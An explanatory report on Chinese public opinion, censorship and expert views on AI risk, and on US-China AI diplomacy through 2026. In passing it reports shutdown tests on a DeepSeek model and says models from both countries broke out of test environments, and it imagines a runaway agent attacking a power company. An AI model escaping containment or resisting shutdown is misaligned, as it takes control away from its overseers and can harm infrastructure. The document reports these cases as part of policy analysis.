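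The government had asked for public comments on the draft, and this request may have protected a sober report of legal objections. Lao's post accused officials of hiding their real purpose and went out to hundreds of thousands of followers. It also appeared just before the party leadership's annual summer meeting at the resort of Beidaihe, a sensitive time for censors. Tone, reach and timing all probably mattered, but there are too few cases to tell which mattered most.

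Discussion of China's isolation follows a similar pattern. Gao Wen, a computer scientist from Peking University, was able to point out in a Shanghai newspaper that Chinese material makes up only 1.3% of the data in the world's large-model datasets. Officials can respond to that figure by collecting more Chinese data, but the censored authors, who also worried about a gap between China and the rest of the world, wanted a less restrictive internet.

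The deleted criticism of AI in creative work remains an exception. Sixth Tone reported in 2026 on a controversy over AI actors in a short drama, so the subject was not forbidden everywhere. But Sixth Tone writes in English, mainly for foreigners, and a popular Chinese account might not be able to publish the same thing.

### Warnings about extinction or loss of control

Chinese censors are not known to have removed any text for warning that AI could cause human extinction or escape human control. Wang describes loss of control as a serious risk, but neither the deleted articles she mentions nor the posts by Lao, Huang and Shen are about it. Such removals could still have happened, since many deletions leave no trace.

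Official behaviour makes such a ban unlikely, however. TC260 has listed loss of control in its framework every year since 2024, so a ban on all warnings of this kind would apply to government documents too. The state-run Global Times also covered Fangcun AI favourably after its shutdown tests on a DeepSeek model.

These warnings are mostly arguments for more control over AI, which suits the party. No known case involves a popular post arguing that the party's own targets for spreading AI make a catastrophe more likely, or urging citizens to organise against those targets, so it is uncertain whether censors would see such a post as advice on safety or as an attack on party policy.

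## Surveys of Chinese opinion and the question of consent

Survey respondents in China are much more positive about AI than those in the United States. In the survey journalists quote most often, 69% of people in China said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% in the United States. Yaqiu Wang, a human rights researcher, argues that this enthusiasm should not be taken for consent, because the state limits what people can read about AI and how they can oppose it. Other writers attribute the enthusiasm to China's rapid growth, its cheap and useful AI products, public trust in regulation, and the limited attention to human extinction in Chinese debate.

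### The 47-country study

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Respondents were asked how the benefits of AI compared with the risks for them personally. The 69% includes everyone who thought the benefits were even slightly greater.

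The researchers randomly assigned each respondent one of four subjects: generative AI, AI that helps doctors diagnose patients, AI that helps managers hire and promote staff, or AI in general. The 69% therefore includes many opinions about AI for medical diagnosis. The researchers also asked about 13 risks, including job loss, cyberattacks and the undermining of human rights, but not about AI escaping human control.

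The Chinese sample was more urban and more educated than the population, with 76% having been to university. Only 10% of respondents were over 65, though the researchers had aimed for 17%. The differences between countries remained after the researchers controlled for age and education, which is reassuring, but statistical adjustment can't account for the views of villagers who never joined an online panel.

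According to a separate summary for China from the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025), 67% of respondents were concerned about negative outcomes from AI, the lowest share among the 47 countries, and 51% had experienced or seen such outcomes. China was also one of only five countries where job loss was the greatest concern or tied for it. Only 10% of Chinese respondents thought the risks outweighed the benefits, so about a fifth must have considered them balanced.

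Gillespie and colleagues had asked some of the same questions in 17 countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Over the next two years, average worry about AI rose in 16 of them and fell slightly in China. But Chinese respondents also became a little less willing to rely on AI and rated it as less trustworthy.

### The survey of elite students

Few surveys have asked people in China about extinction. Corvino and Li (2024) report the most detailed one in *Survey*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group. In April 2024 they questioned 1,028 students, about half from Tsinghua University and half from Peking University, through online forums open only to current students.

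Of these students, 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society, and 7% disagreed. When they ranked possible causes of human extinction, they put AI that does not share human aims last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. American adults had also ranked AI last when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question in 2023.

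Corvino and Li took most of their questions from American polls. The table compares some of their results with the American ones they cite, from Rethink Priorities and the polling company YouGov.

| Subject | Chinese students, April 2024 | American adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing large AI systems for six months | 35% for, 43% against | 51–61% for, 19–25% against |
| AI as a threat to the human race | 17% agreed, 64% disagreed | 44% thought extinction very or somewhat likely |
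| AI's effects on one's own daily life | 49% worried little or not at all | 72% worried little or not at all |
| AI becoming more intelligent than humans | 50% expected it | 67% thought it at least moderately likely |
| Government regulation of AI | 85% for, 6% against | 70% for, 21% against |

The students were less afraid of extinction than the Americans but seem to have been more worried about AI in their own lives. The comparison is rough because the students came from two elite universities, while the Americans were adults of all ages, and the surveys were conducted a year apart with some differences in wording. Still, it suggests that the usual contrast between optimistic Chinese and fearful Americans depends on the question asked.

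Wording also made a large difference in an earlier Chinese poll by the Center for Long-Term AI, which Zeng Yi runs. About 27% of respondents supported a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and under 6% chose another option, a pause on all research into large models. Yet 91% wanted a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance for every large model used in social services. A newspaper could have cited the poll as evidence either that the Chinese public rejected a slowdown or that it overwhelmingly demanded safety rules.

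When asked to rank the risks of AI, 27% of the students put surveillance or loss of privacy first, more than chose any other risk. Existential risk received the second-largest number of first places. The students had ranked AI low among causes of extinction, but that question compared it with dangers such as nuclear war rather than with other risks of AI.

### Polls from 2026

The gap was still there in 2026, when the polling company Ipsos (2026) found in its AI Monitor that 77% of respondents in China expected that more use of AI would improve the economy, compared with 65% in India. Most also thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. In Australia and New Zealand, more people expected economic harm than improvement.

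Stanford University's 2026 AI Index also compares China with the United States, but published accounts of it disagree. An essay in Asterisk magazine reports that more than 85% of Chinese respondents and less than 45% of Americans saw AI as more beneficial than harmful. Old North Whale Review's *Why the West Fears AI and China Doesn't* gives 83% and 39%, which may be figures from the previous year's edition. Both accounts put the gap at more than 40 points. The Index has usually taken these numbers from Ipsos, so it probably shouldn't count as a separate poll.

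The gap also predates ChatGPT and the government's AI Plus campaign, so neither can have created it. In an Ipsos survey published in January 2022, which Corvino and Li cite, 78% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI.

### Control, not consent

Wang quoted the 69% figure in June 2026 and warned against taking Chinese acceptance of AI at face value. Her argument has several parts that need different evidence.

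The Chinese state promotes AI as the route to national strength and censors some of the articles that question it, so people form their opinions from one-sided information. A survey respondent may therefore answer honestly and still hold a view that the government helped to produce.

China has also dismantled most of its independent advocacy groups, so private worries about AI rarely become public pressure. Wang adds that AI surveillance makes opposition to the technology even harder to organise, because facial recognition and monitoring software expose activists to the state when they try to find each other, communicate and act together.

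Her conclusion is mainly for American diplomats, who were preparing to discuss AI safety with Beijing. She thinks they would be wrong to treat the government's priorities as the full range of Chinese concerns.

Wang does not claim that KPMG's respondents were lying. She describes many Chinese users as pragmatists who readily adopt useful, affordable tools, and she accepts that they can complain about scams and job losses. Her argument doesn't depend on the 69% figure being false, because even if every respondent answered sincerely, the state would still have shaped what they knew and prevented those who disagreed from organising.

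Censorship may have raised China's figure somewhat, but much of the gap with the United States would probably exist without it. Nigeria's figure was higher than China's, at 74%. India has opposition parties and independent unions, and its figure was 55%, still well above the American one. On average, half the respondents in emerging economies thought the benefits were greater, compared with 38% in advanced economies.

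### Growth, and the fear of missing out

Reporters and scholars who know China well tend to begin with its recent history when they explain Chinese optimism about AI. *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?*, a March 2026 New York Times article by the paper's Beijing correspondent Vivian Wang, quotes the technology writer Afra Wang on her grandmother, who once walked five hours to buy a clock and now shops on a smartphone while delivery drones fly over her flat. People whose lives have improved this much with each new technology may reasonably expect the next one to help too. Many Chinese people are also proud that their country can compete with the United States. When a Chinese company released a video generator that alarmed Hollywood in early 2026, a hashtag about foreigners' praise for it became one of the top trends on Chinese social media.

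Asterisk draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same decades. By the end of 1999 more than 24 million people had lost their jobs in the state sector, many of them in the industrial northeast. The state presented the change as inevitable, and those who failed to find new work often got the blame. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, in which people rush towards each new opportunity because they expect nobody to help them if they miss it. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic courses on AI, and in 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have an AI agent installed.

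On this account, someone who calls AI beneficial may mean that it is too important to ignore. Chinese parents once thought the same about learning English, whether or not their children ever used it. When a survey offers a choice between benefits and risks, this anxious respondent gives the same answer as a delighted one. KPMG's finding that job loss is a leading worry in China fits the argument, but it doesn't show how many of the 69% were anxious. To find out, researchers would have to ask people whether they felt free to do without AI.

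### Useful products and trust in the rules

The more practical explanation is that people like the AI products they use. The New York Times describes driverless taxis in more than a dozen cities, medical chatbots that save patients from waiting in line, and AI assistants in map and shopping apps. Most leading Chinese models are free, and companies have given away money and luxury cars to attract users. In KPMG's survey, 89% of Chinese respondents used AI at least every few months, compared with 53% of Americans, and 82% of Chinese respondents had experienced or observed benefits from AI.

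This explanation also fits the other countries best. Regular use was above 80% in Nigeria, India and Egypt, all of which were more positive about AI than the United States. But people who already like AI are more likely to try it, so the survey can't show how much of the approval comes from use.

The two countries differ even more in how much they trust the rules. In China, 69% of respondents thought current laws and safeguards were enough to make AI safe, compared with 29% in the United States. China also had the highest share of respondents among the 47 countries who knew of a law or policy on AI, though this was only 49%. Across the study, people who considered the safeguards adequate tended to trust AI more (a correlation of 0.67). Some Chinese parents told the newspaper they let their children use AI toys because the government would not permit anything harmful.

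This trust is partly justified because the CAC reviews public chatbots, but that review does not cover frontier risks. Parents may be right about the toy but still overestimate how well the state guards against a dangerous frontier model.

Some of the trust in regulation that pollsters measure could itself result from censorship, so trust is not a true alternative to Wang's explanation. Censors have removed posts about crashes of self-driving cars, according to The New York Times, and people who hear of fewer failures will have more faith in the safeguards. No survey has separated the effect of censorship from other sources of trust, for instance by telling a random half of its respondents about an accident.

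### How much people hear about extinction

The blog Old North Whale Review claims that warnings from AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton have rarely started a serious conversation in China, either among the public or in the industry. People there discuss AI as a threat to jobs or an opportunity, and sellers of training courses profit from the fear. The claim is an impression unsupported by any count of articles, but it is consistent with the students' low concern about extinction.

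The Chinese press has covered the subject, though. In February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview in which Zeng Yi discussed the dangers of superintelligence with a People's Daily commentator, under a headline in favor of slow development. Tsinghua and Peking University students are also better placed than almost anyone in China to encounter such arguments, because both universities do research on AI safety. Lack of exposure is therefore a more plausible explanation of the general public's views than of the students', the only group researchers have questioned closely.

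### Testing whether respondents hide their views

All these surveys asked people directly, and respondents in an authoritarian state may give the answer they consider safe. Corvino and Li raise this problem and were most concerned about the questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States, where the popular answers matched government policy. Their survey was anonymous, but students had to submit their WeChat IDs to receive a payment of 3 to 20 yuan, and a cautious student might have wondered who could see the IDs.

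The ranking of surveillance suggests that fear didn't determine every answer, because a student who only wanted to please officials could easily have chosen misinformation. But "surveillance or loss of privacy" can also refer to companies misusing data, which is safe to complain about.

Political scientists have a better way of checking, called a list experiment, which lets people admit to an opinion without revealing it to the interviewer. The researcher divides respondents at random into two groups. People in one group read a few harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. People in the other group do the same, but their list also includes a sensitive statement. The groups should otherwise be alike, so any difference between their averages comes from the extra statement.

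Suppose that 1,000 people see three statements, about sport, food and travel, and agree with 1.60 of them on average. Another 1,000 see the same three plus "The government is spreading AI too fast", and agree with 1.95 on average.

estimated agreement = 1.95 − 1.60 = 0.35, or 35%

If only 15% of a third group agree when an interviewer asks them directly, about 20% of people are hiding their opinion. Nobody can tell who they are, because a person who answers "two" might have agreed with any two statements.

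This privacy makes the estimate less precise. If individual answers typically vary by about 0.9 around the average, the margin of error on the 35% is about 8 percentage points. With 250 people in each group, it would be about 16 points, and the experiment would only just detect the 20-point gap. Someone who agrees with all four statements reveals the sensitive opinion, so researchers choose harmless statements that few people would all accept. Careless respondents may also lose count in the longer list, which makes the sensitive view look rarer than it is.

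List experiments in China have found that many respondents conceal their political views. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states*, ran four in an online survey and found support for the regime 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points lower than when they asked directly. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, put support for the party at 50–70%, while direct questions usually produce more than 90%. Both teams used support as the sensitive item, so if respondents counted carelessly, concealment would have looked somewhat larger than it was.

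No known published list experiment has asked Chinese respondents about AI, and the political results give only a rough idea of how much people might exaggerate their approval of it. If they exaggerated by 26 points, the Chinese figure would fall from 69% to 43%, still above the American 35%. If they exaggerated by 40, it would fall to 29%. But telling a stranger that you dislike hospital software is much safer than saying that you oppose the party, so the correction for KPMG's question is probably far smaller than either. It could be large for a question about police use of facial recognition.

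### Approval and consent

The surveys are good evidence that educated, urban Chinese people like the AI products they use and expect more from them. Different pollsters have found this repeatedly since 2022, and figures are similar in countries with freer debate. Respondents would have to lie implausibly often to account for the whole gap with the United States.

These surveys are poor evidence about frontier risk. KPMG asked mostly about everyday uses of AI, and the only detailed answers on extinction come from two universities in April 2024, before the AI incidents that alarmed people in 2026. Opinion may have changed since then. In March 2026, The New York Times reported signs of growing concern about deepfakes, copyright and jobs.

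Consent is even harder to measure with a poll, because it requires that people could have refused. None of these surveys asked whether citizens wanted a say in how fast the government spreads AI or where the police may use it. Wang is right that public silence on that question proves little. But she has no measurement of hidden opposition either, and the available answers suggest that people want AI governed, not that they secretly want it stopped. In KPMG's survey, 63% of Chinese respondents said AI needed regulation, and more than a third of the students would have accepted a worldwide pause, although their government was urging the country to adopt AI as quickly as it could.

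## Chinese scientists, officials and the 2026 call to slow AI development

Chinese experts disagree in print about how dangerous advanced AI is, and the scientists who build and study it seem to be the most worried. Their worry had little visible effect in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development and for Chinese cooperation. Chinese state media treated the proposal as an attempt to hold China back. But later that month, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks, and in November Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control.

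### The review of 102 texts

The broadest evidence on expert opinion comes from *Beijing will not pace the frontier*, the October 2026 SemiAnalysis study that also counted safety disclosures. The firm reviewed 102 Chinese texts on AI published between 2023 and September 2026. Frontier risk or loss of control came up in 86% of the texts by technical scientists, but only 22% of those by legal scholars and 23% by officials.

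SemiAnalysis also found that 22 of the 42 technical texts called for allowing development only when safety conditions are met. None of the texts by legal scholars, policy scholars or officials did.

A safety condition, such as requiring developers to pass a test before they train a larger model, is weaker than a call to slow down, because a scientist who supports it may expect developers to pass easily. But developers who fail have to wait. Just over half the technical texts therefore accept that development should wait when a safety condition isn't met, a principle that China's official documents leave out.

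These percentages depend heavily on which texts the review included. A search for articles about AI risk would mostly find scientists who already worry about it, because computer scientists who don't worry have little reason to write about it. Legal scholars tend to write about AI in response to a bill or court case, and then they focus on liability or data. The gap between the professions may partly reflect what prompts each to write about AI.

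If a few prolific authors wrote many of the 42 technical texts, the 22 that set conditions might also represent only ten or so scientists. If the remaining 60 texts were split evenly among legal scholars, policy scholars and officials, each group would have 20. A figure of 22% would then be four or five texts, and one more or less would change it by five percentage points.

Statements by Chinese officials are also difficult to code because officials favor stock phrases that sound like conditions. A party study guide to the 2024 plenum said that safety must not be sacrificed for development. One reader could count that as a safety condition, and another as a slogan with no consequences for any developer. The second reader might be more generous to an equally vague statement from a scientist known for worrying about AI.

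The difference between 22 of 42 and none is still far too large to be due to chance in a small sample. Different coding might find a few officials who set conditions, but it would probably not eliminate the difference. The review is good evidence that scientists write about frontier risk differently from officials, but much weaker evidence of what share of Chinese scientists hold any particular view.

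### Scientists, think tanks and officials

The most worried scientists are well known and well connected. Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi, both linked to CnAISDA, have warned of human extinction from AI. In February 2026, China Daily published an interview with Zeng under a headline in favour of slow development, which shows that the idea was acceptable in the state press seven months before the same newspaper attacked Amodei for proposing it.

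Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines three senior figures: Huang Tiejun of BAAI, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University. It argues that Xi does not dictate all Chinese policy and that debate among intellectual leaders helps to frame it. The monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Concordia AI figures cited in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026).

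Think tanks closer to the government are divided. According to Concordia AI, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted in a report that very advanced AI could escape control, but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. The think tank was probably CAICT, since it had also just published tests of coding models. An expert at a leading national security think tank was more alarmed, warning that people could lose control of AI and that the technology could lead great powers to misjudge each other's strategy (AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter).

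Other scientists talk more about weaknesses in the field, or about winning. Song-Chun Zhu, who has called the field chaotic in substance, has less reason to fear that today's models will soon get out of control. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has sounded like a confident competitor. In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that by early 2027 a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the most advanced American model available. Tang replied that it "won't take that long", according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

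Tang's company had promised in Seoul to withhold any model whose risks it could not reduce enough. A developer can hold both positions, but the promise will be hardest to keep when the company catches up with its American rivals.

Chinese officials tend to describe the danger from AI as coming from abroad or lying in the future. On 13 September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. Reuters also reports that Sun Lei, China's deputy representative to the United Nations, urged governments that month to be cautious with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. Neither remark implies that Chinese developers should scale back their work.

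### Xi's speech in July

Xi had set out the official position at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. In a passage translated by ChinaTalk, he said that China must pay great attention to AI's risks and build systems of law, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He then said that it must "ensure that artificial intelligence always remains under human control". The list of systems closely followed what the Politburo had called for in April 2025, but the sentence about human control was more pointed.

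The speech also addressed who should make the rules. Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and "placing one country's security over that of others", phrases that refer to American export controls without naming them. The Korea Times sees a tension between these passages and the one on human control, because Washington could use AI safety, like national security, to justify restrictions on China.

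In *Kimi and Xi*, staff of the newsletter ChinaTalk call Xi's speech his most substantive on AI so far. Irene Zhang thinks his opening reference to the Dartmouth workshop, the 1956 American meeting that gave the field its name, was a small gesture of friendship to the United States. A long middle section on inclusiveness and cultural diversity seems meant for developing countries. The host, Jordan Schneider, finds Xi's delivery most enthusiastic when he discusses open source.

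Xi did not explain how a government can keep an open model under human control once people abroad have downloaded it. He also did not say that keeping control might require China to develop AI more slowly.

### The reaction to Amodei's proposal

Amodei wanted American laboratories to "pace the frontier" by slowing development of the most capable models if safeguards could not keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk supported him. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains two parts of the plan. An independent evaluator would work inside each laboratory with continuing access to model training. Agreed checkpoints would apply when a model showed specified dangerous capabilities.

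Accepting this would have been a large change for China. Its regulators can inspect a company's training data and algorithms, but only if the company offers a service to the public. Zhao points out that no Chinese rule gives an independent outsider a continuing role in a laboratory during a model's development. The third edition of TC260's framework, published the same week, recommends that developers check safety during training but gives evaluators no right to be present.

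China Daily described the American companies' alliance as "a coordinated play" to blunt China's AI advance, win favourable policies at home, and keep investors enthusiastic about American AI. It compared the proposal to a club that wrote its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and said that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes the China Daily article at length.

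The complaint about exclusion was only partly fair. Amodei had asked for Chinese cooperation, but he started with American companies. He had also repeatedly accused Chinese laboratories of illegal distillation, which means training their models on the answers of his company's stronger ones. In Beijing, his request could easily look like an invitation to join a plan that others had already written.

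The Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering" but supported safeguards against losing control of AI. China Daily ended its attack with a similar concession, saying that the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone" and recommending the planned dialogue between them.

The Chinese reply was hostile to Amodei but accepted the danger he described. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, says Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem.

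The American government rejected the idea too. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. China Daily had said the same campaign was meant to hold China back.

### Who would gain from a slowdown

ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are about six or seven months behind American ones. They keep up partly through distillation, published research and methods that American companies have already shown to work. The analysis estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind.

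The effect of a slowdown would depend on its form. If American laboratories accepted limits on computing power or on using AI to automate their research, they would lose part of their lead but probably not all of it. If they kept developing models but delayed each release by six months, Chinese laboratories would wait six months longer for new models to learn from. The gap in actual capability might then stay the same or widen.

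The first case therefore gives some support to Trump's suspicion, and the second to China Daily's. The estimates are uncertain because nobody knows exactly how much Chinese companies learn from American models. The analysis also covers an American slowdown without an agreement. If both countries slowed down equally, the gap would stay about the same, and China would in effect be agreeing to remain second while the agreement lasted.

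### Distrust of American motives

Chinese officials already had reasons for suspicion when Amodei wrote. Washington had cited national security to justify chip controls and blacklists, one of which included BAAI. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned before the September summit that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a state media article that accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

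Some American writers give this fear a basis. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith and recommends both a narrow dialogue and "maximum pressure" on export controls. A Chinese official who read this could reasonably conclude that safety and containment are parts of one policy.

The two countries are also in a commercial dispute over distillation. Schaefer says China now describes American attempts to ban it as an unfair trading practice and as proof that Washington wants technological hegemony. Amodei was an especially poor messenger because his company was one of the main accusers in this dispute.

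Distrust explains the tone of the Chinese reaction well, and probably why the newspapers attacked Amodei's motives more than his arguments. It does not explain why China had no slowdown proposal of its own, since a government that wanted slower development but suspected Anthropic could have proposed one through the United Nations or WAICO. Chinese proposals for international rules have concentrated on other measures. For example, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference suggested a UN-centred framework with cross-border evaluations, early warning and emergency response.

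### Growth and catching up

The state's economic plans give it a more direct reason to refuse. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) reports that Beijing wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries. It also finds that Chinese policy discussion focuses less than American discussion on a race to human-level AI, and more on uses in factories, hospitals and farms.

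This emphasis could make China's government either more or less willing to accept a pause in frontier AI development. A government that mainly wants people to use AI could accept a pause, because existing models would already be good enough for most factories. But it may also see little point in one, since the danger Amodei described comes from a race it does not think it is in. China's older plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 makes acceptance less likely.

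In *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, Schaefer says she thinks Beijing sees AI as a decade-long contest over whose technology developing countries use, who sets the global rules, and whose industries profit most. This would explain why officials sometimes tighten regulation and accept slower model releases, even though they want China to win.

Chinese officials have accepted delays before. Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told ChinaTalk that companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out their rules for chatbots. Since then, companies have had to spend many hours on compliance, nearly all of it on political and social content. Growth targets evidently did not prevent a delay when the Communist Party thought its control of information was at stake.

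A slowdown could put China's AI start-ups out of business. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu are not profitable and have to keep releasing new models to raise money, according to Hindustan Times. An analyst at the research firm Morningstar says that for such companies, "stalling out is an existential risk". The large technology groups could rely on their other income during a pause, but they have less reason to support one if it would protect the lead of OpenAI and Anthropic.

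The desire for growth is the best single explanation of why Beijing did not want a slowdown, because it would still apply if someone Beijing fully trusted had proposed one. It also fits the United States, where Trump's government did not share China's distrust of Washington but still rejected a slowdown, largely because it wanted to stay ahead.

### What officials and scholars can say

China Daily, the Global Times and the foreign ministry all speak for the state or the party in some way, so their agreement in September shows the official position but not what Chinese experts thought of Amodei. About a third of the elite students surveyed in 2024 favoured a six-month pause, which suggests some support in China for the general idea of a slowdown, but the official reaction did not reflect that support.

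The SemiAnalysis review is consistent with limits on what officials may say. An official cannot easily write that development should wait for safety when party documents call development the first priority. Legal and policy scholars who hope to advise ministries have reason to keep their language close to the party's. Computer scientists can speak more freely, perhaps because officials regard their warnings as technical advice.

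But a similar pattern could appear without any pressure. Lawyers know less than computer scientists about deceptive models, and officials in most countries are reluctant to tell a growing industry to wait. American officials can speak against their president at much lower risk than Chinese officials can, and the US government still refused to slow AI development. Chinese censors have suppressed critics of surveillance, but they are not known to have deleted a warning about loss of control over AI.

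It would be more informative to see what happened to a Chinese professor who endorsed Amodei's plan to a large audience and blamed the party's growth targets for the danger. Until there is such a case, limits on speech mainly explain why the silence of officials and policy scholars is such weak evidence of their private opinions. These limits probably had less to do with the government's decision, which its economic interests and distrust of Washington can explain on their own.

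### The talks with the United States

China and the United States first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, during Joe Biden's presidency. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy at Biden's National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first gave the idea "the cold shoulder". It was unhappy about export controls and about holding talks as competition intensified. It later decided that taking part had little downside and that other countries expected the two leading powers to act.

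The Geneva meeting went badly. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). A former sceptic's complaint is still common in Washington. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) quotes an expert who said that Beijing had used the talks mainly to gather information about the United States. She suggested judging future talks by whether China sends technical experts.

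In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks then stopped for about two years. Trump's officials mocked AI safety when they took office. According to Gewirtz, they changed their minds in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic briefed them on what Mythos could do in cyberattacks.

AI came up again when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. A few days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, counted planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important results, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.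 A Fudan University centre thought the visit had moved AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue, though it noted the American chip controls (Fudan University, 2026).

| Meeting | Result on AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | First official talks | The two sides came to discuss different subjects |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to start a dialogue | Few details |
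| Washington, September 2026 | Dialogue to meet by November; a channel for incidents | No limits on development |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks | New American chip rules three days earlier |

Xi's state visit to Washington in late September came less than two weeks after Amodei's proposal. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xi called for joint efforts to prevent misuse of AI and repeated that people must control it. Neither government agreed to slow down. Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same.

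The United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of certain AI incidents that affect national security, and this incident channel may be the most useful result. Both countries' models had broken out of test environments that summer. If a runaway agent attacked a Chinese power company from an American server, Beijing would urgently want to know whether the American military was responsible, and a prompt message could prevent retaliation.

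Such a channel works only if a government admits embarrassing facts quickly, and Schaefer doubts that China would. She thinks only a major security incident could make Beijing restrict its open models, but expects it to act as it did with Covid, restricting access before sharing what had happened. American companies and agencies may not be much more willing to report their own failures to Beijing.

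### Shenzhen

Xi and Trump met for the third time that year on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination "to guard against safety risks of artificial intelligence" and ensure that AI always remains under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). In July he had spoken of human control mostly as a task for laws and monitoring systems. Asking the United States to help guard against the risks was a real change, but he did not commit anyone to a test, threshold or date.

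The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for relations in general, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, reports in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, but this is unconfirmed. According to the same report, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it, so any guardrails were probably at an early stage. It is unclear whether the new dialogue had met by its November deadline.

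Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Chinese companies had been renting computing power abroad to get around earlier controls. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the new rules.

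The rules may slow Chinese AI more than any appeal from Amodei could have. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company would train its Hunyuan models more slowly and delay updates. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can draw on stockpiles of Nvidia chips, but start-ups are in a much weaker position. Chinese companies may still find computing power in other countries, and a large number of less advanced Nvidia chips are reportedly stored in Hong Kong.

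A slowdown imposed this way has few of the safety benefits Amodei wanted. It does not put evaluators inside laboratories, and a company short of computing power may be tempted to cut back on testing. It also gives Chinese officials another reason to believe that Americans who talk about pacing AI mean slowing China's AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists chips and export controls among the main unresolved disputes. The two presidents are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
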